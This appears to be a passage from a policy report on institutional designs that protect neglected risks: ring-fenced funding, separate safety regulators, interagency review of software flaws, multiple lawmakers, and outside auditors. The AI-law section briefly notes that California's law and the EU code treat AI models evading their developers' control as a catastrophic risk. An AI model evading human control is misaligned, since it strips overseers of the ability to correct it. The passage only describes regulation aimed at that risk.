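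Ethics funding set as a percentage of a program's budget, rather than as a fixed sum, grows with the program. If the budget rises from $100 million to $400 million, a 5 percent rule raises the ethics money from $5 million to $20 million without another political fight. The Human Genome Project's ethics program funded research on privacy, genetic testing and discrimination before most people had any reason to worry about them. The program does not seem to have held back the science, since the project finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

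The ethics program's influence on policy is harder to establish. In 2008 Congress barred health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. Researchers with ethics grants had studied the problem for years, but patient groups and scientists had also campaigned for the law. It did not cover life or disability insurance. In 1992 a House committee had argued that the program was poorly placed to turn research into policy and recommended an independent commission. The program's outside working group disbanded in 1997.

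Protected funding can sustain research on a subject without giving anyone the power to act on the findings. Such protection can also apply to funding for the dominant risk. Arizona's health director, for example, had federal money for bioterrorism that she could not spend on other services facing cuts.

### Separating promotion from safety

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted commercial nuclear power and regulated its safety. Milton Shaw, who directed its reactor development, was devoted to a new design called the breeder reactor. In the early 1970s he moved money to the breeder from safety research on ordinary reactors, which utilities were already building in large numbers. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's experts admitted doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

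In 1973 the commission's chair, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division. Congress went further in October 1974 and abolished the commission. It gave research and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The split removed the conflict between goals that Biber described, but it did not immediately change people's habits. The new regulator inherited much of the old commission's staff. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission investigated and concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator.

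Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A parliamentary investigation blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the government, regulators and the plant's owner, and Japan then created a separate regulator. This supports the case for separating regulation from promotion, but the comparison between the two countries is not controlled, because their exposure to earthquakes and tsunamis is very different.

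A regulator responsible only for safety is biased toward caution, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for useful plants that nobody builds. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in 2025 Donald Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Safety regulation stays separate from industry promotion only as long as politicians support the separation. The United States has not tried this separation for AI, and its federal testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business.

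### Giving rival interests a seat

Some conflicts remain no matter how a government organizes its agencies, such as whether to exploit a software flaw or disclose it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process brings together the agencies with a stake in that decision.

Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, the review board has members from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, the CIA, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and how its discovery would affect American companies and allies. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that objects can appeal to the National Security Council.

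The process ensures that at least one participant has a duty to argue for defense, but how often that participant prevails is much harder to determine. The NSA announced in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but a few withheld flaws can matter more than many disclosed ones. The government's first public count under a later reporting law showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. It did not reveal how many it kept, so outsiders cannot calculate the share disclosed.

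Agencies can also keep a flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. The board also considers only the interests its members represent. The health department has no permanent seat, although flaws like the one behind WannaCry can disrupt hospitals. No independent evaluation has compared the board's decisions with the harm that followed.

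### Several lawmakers

If one government neglects a risk, another may address it, as some state regulators did with the dangers of nuclear power. In AI policy, American states and the European Union now address risks that other governments neglect.

| Rule | Starts | What it asks of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
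| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, compares the three state laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called the Illinois law the first in any state to require such audits.

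These rules have kept loss of control in law while the federal center's mandate did not mention it. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developers or users. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the EU code names four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

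The two lists overlap heavily. Governments that copy one another or consult the same experts can all neglect the same danger, as the nations of the United Kingdom did with pandemics. The first draft of the EU code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final version left it out of the four named risks. Companies that sign the code must still consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but the named ones are much harder to skip.

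Separate AI laws together tend to cover a wider range of risks than the new laws on frontier models do. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy on their own, and since January 2026 it has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. A legislature that addresses catastrophes and hiring in separate laws does not have to decide which risk is central to AI policy.

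Companies bear part of the costs because they must track different definitions and deadlines. This would burden small developers more than large ones, though the main duties in the state laws apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The larger threat to these laws is the federal campaign to override them. US federal courts are less of a threat to the EU, but its code depends on companies' cooperation, and Meta refused to sign it.

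None of these rules has been in force long enough to show whether it prevents harm. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because it was still uncertain how well such measures work. Expert opinion can help a legislature choose among proposals, but it doesn't measure their results.

### Outside reviewers

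People who work on a dominant threat may not notice what they have stopped doing. Auditors can, because they examine the whole agency and do not depend on its budget. In July 2005, a GAO audit correctly showed how far terrorism had come to dominate American emergency planning, but Hurricane Katrina struck the next month, leaving little time to correct the imbalance.

The stockpile is a more encouraging case, because officials began ranking threats in its reviews after GAO criticized them for not doing so. Covid-19 had also embarrassed the department, so GAO's criticism may not be the only reason for the change. GAO reports that agencies carry out roughly 70 to 75 percent of its recommendations within four years. That figure includes many small administrative fixes and does not measure whether agencies pay attention to a wider range of risks.

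Reviewers can give the right advice for years without effect. Mark Walport, Britain's chief scientific adviser, urged the government in 2013 and twice in 2014 to use its risk assessment to prevent emergencies as well as to deal with their aftermath. He told the Covid-19 Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". The government did not commission an external review of the assessment until January 2021, a year into the pandemic.

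The *International AI Safety Report* offers outside review on a larger scale. In it, Bengio and other independent experts summarize the evidence without recommending particular policies. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept the same facts, but it also lets them praise the report without changing anything. Because a yearly report can fall behind the technology, the writers issued two shorter updates between the first two editions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes one of them in *Second key update* (2025).

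Reviewers also have to choose which topics to cover. A government that relied on the 2026 edition alone would learn little about bias, privacy or copyright. No one has evaluated whether the report has changed any government's priorities.

### How strong the evidence is

A design can protect neglected work without reducing harm, so the table gives a separate assessment of each. The designs with the best evidence that they protect such work come first.

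| Design | Evidence that it protects neglected work | Evidence that it reduces harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced funding | Strong: ethics research kept its share of the genome budget | Weak: it may have helped produce one law |
| Separate safety body | Fairly strong: safety research escaped the promoters' control | Weak: few accidents and no good comparison |
| All-hazards planning | Moderate: the same staff and agencies served several emergencies | Limited: useful in particular outbreaks |
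| Outside review | Moderate: some agencies changed after audits | No evaluation |
| Several lawmakers | Moderate: states acted where Washington did not | Too early to tell |
| National risk assessment | Mixed: it lists many risks but missed a coronavirus pandemic | No evaluation |
| Forum for rival interests | Weak: the government publishes only partial counts | No evaluation |

National risk assessment ranks low partly because the Covid-19 Inquiry examined it so closely. No public inquiry has studied the Vulnerabilities Equities Process with the same access to documents and witnesses. The rankings also do not mean that a government should use only the top design. A fixed share of money can protect a known subject, but someone first has to notice that the subject needs protection.

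### The price of balance

Spreading effort evenly can leave every risk with too little. Suppose an agency has 30 specialists and six risks, and a team needs at least ten people to run a laboratory around the clock. An even split puts five people on each risk, too few to run a laboratory. Concentrating on three risks produces three working laboratories and leaves the other three risks uncovered, which is probably better. The problem is real in Britain, where the register has 95 risks and Hammond's office struggled to assess more than one pandemic scenario.

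Real emergencies can also justify focusing heavily on one risk. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines and paid companies to begin manufacturing before trials had finished. Regulators authorized the first vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic code. A committee that had to satisfy advocates for every other disease would almost certainly have moved more slowly. After September 11, the FBI had good reason to reassign agents quickly, since nobody knew whether more attacks were coming.

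Getting reassigned staff back is harder. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which Congress passed in October 2006, tried to allow temporary help while preventing permanent losses. It bars the homeland security secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions or diverting them to another part of the department for its continuing use. The secretary may still lend FEMA's staff if that does not reduce the agency's ability to do its job. In August 2025, during hurricane season, the department sent some of FEMA's human resources and security staff to immigration enforcement for 90 days to speed up hiring there. Until a large storm arrives, it is hard to judge whether such a loan weakens FEMA.
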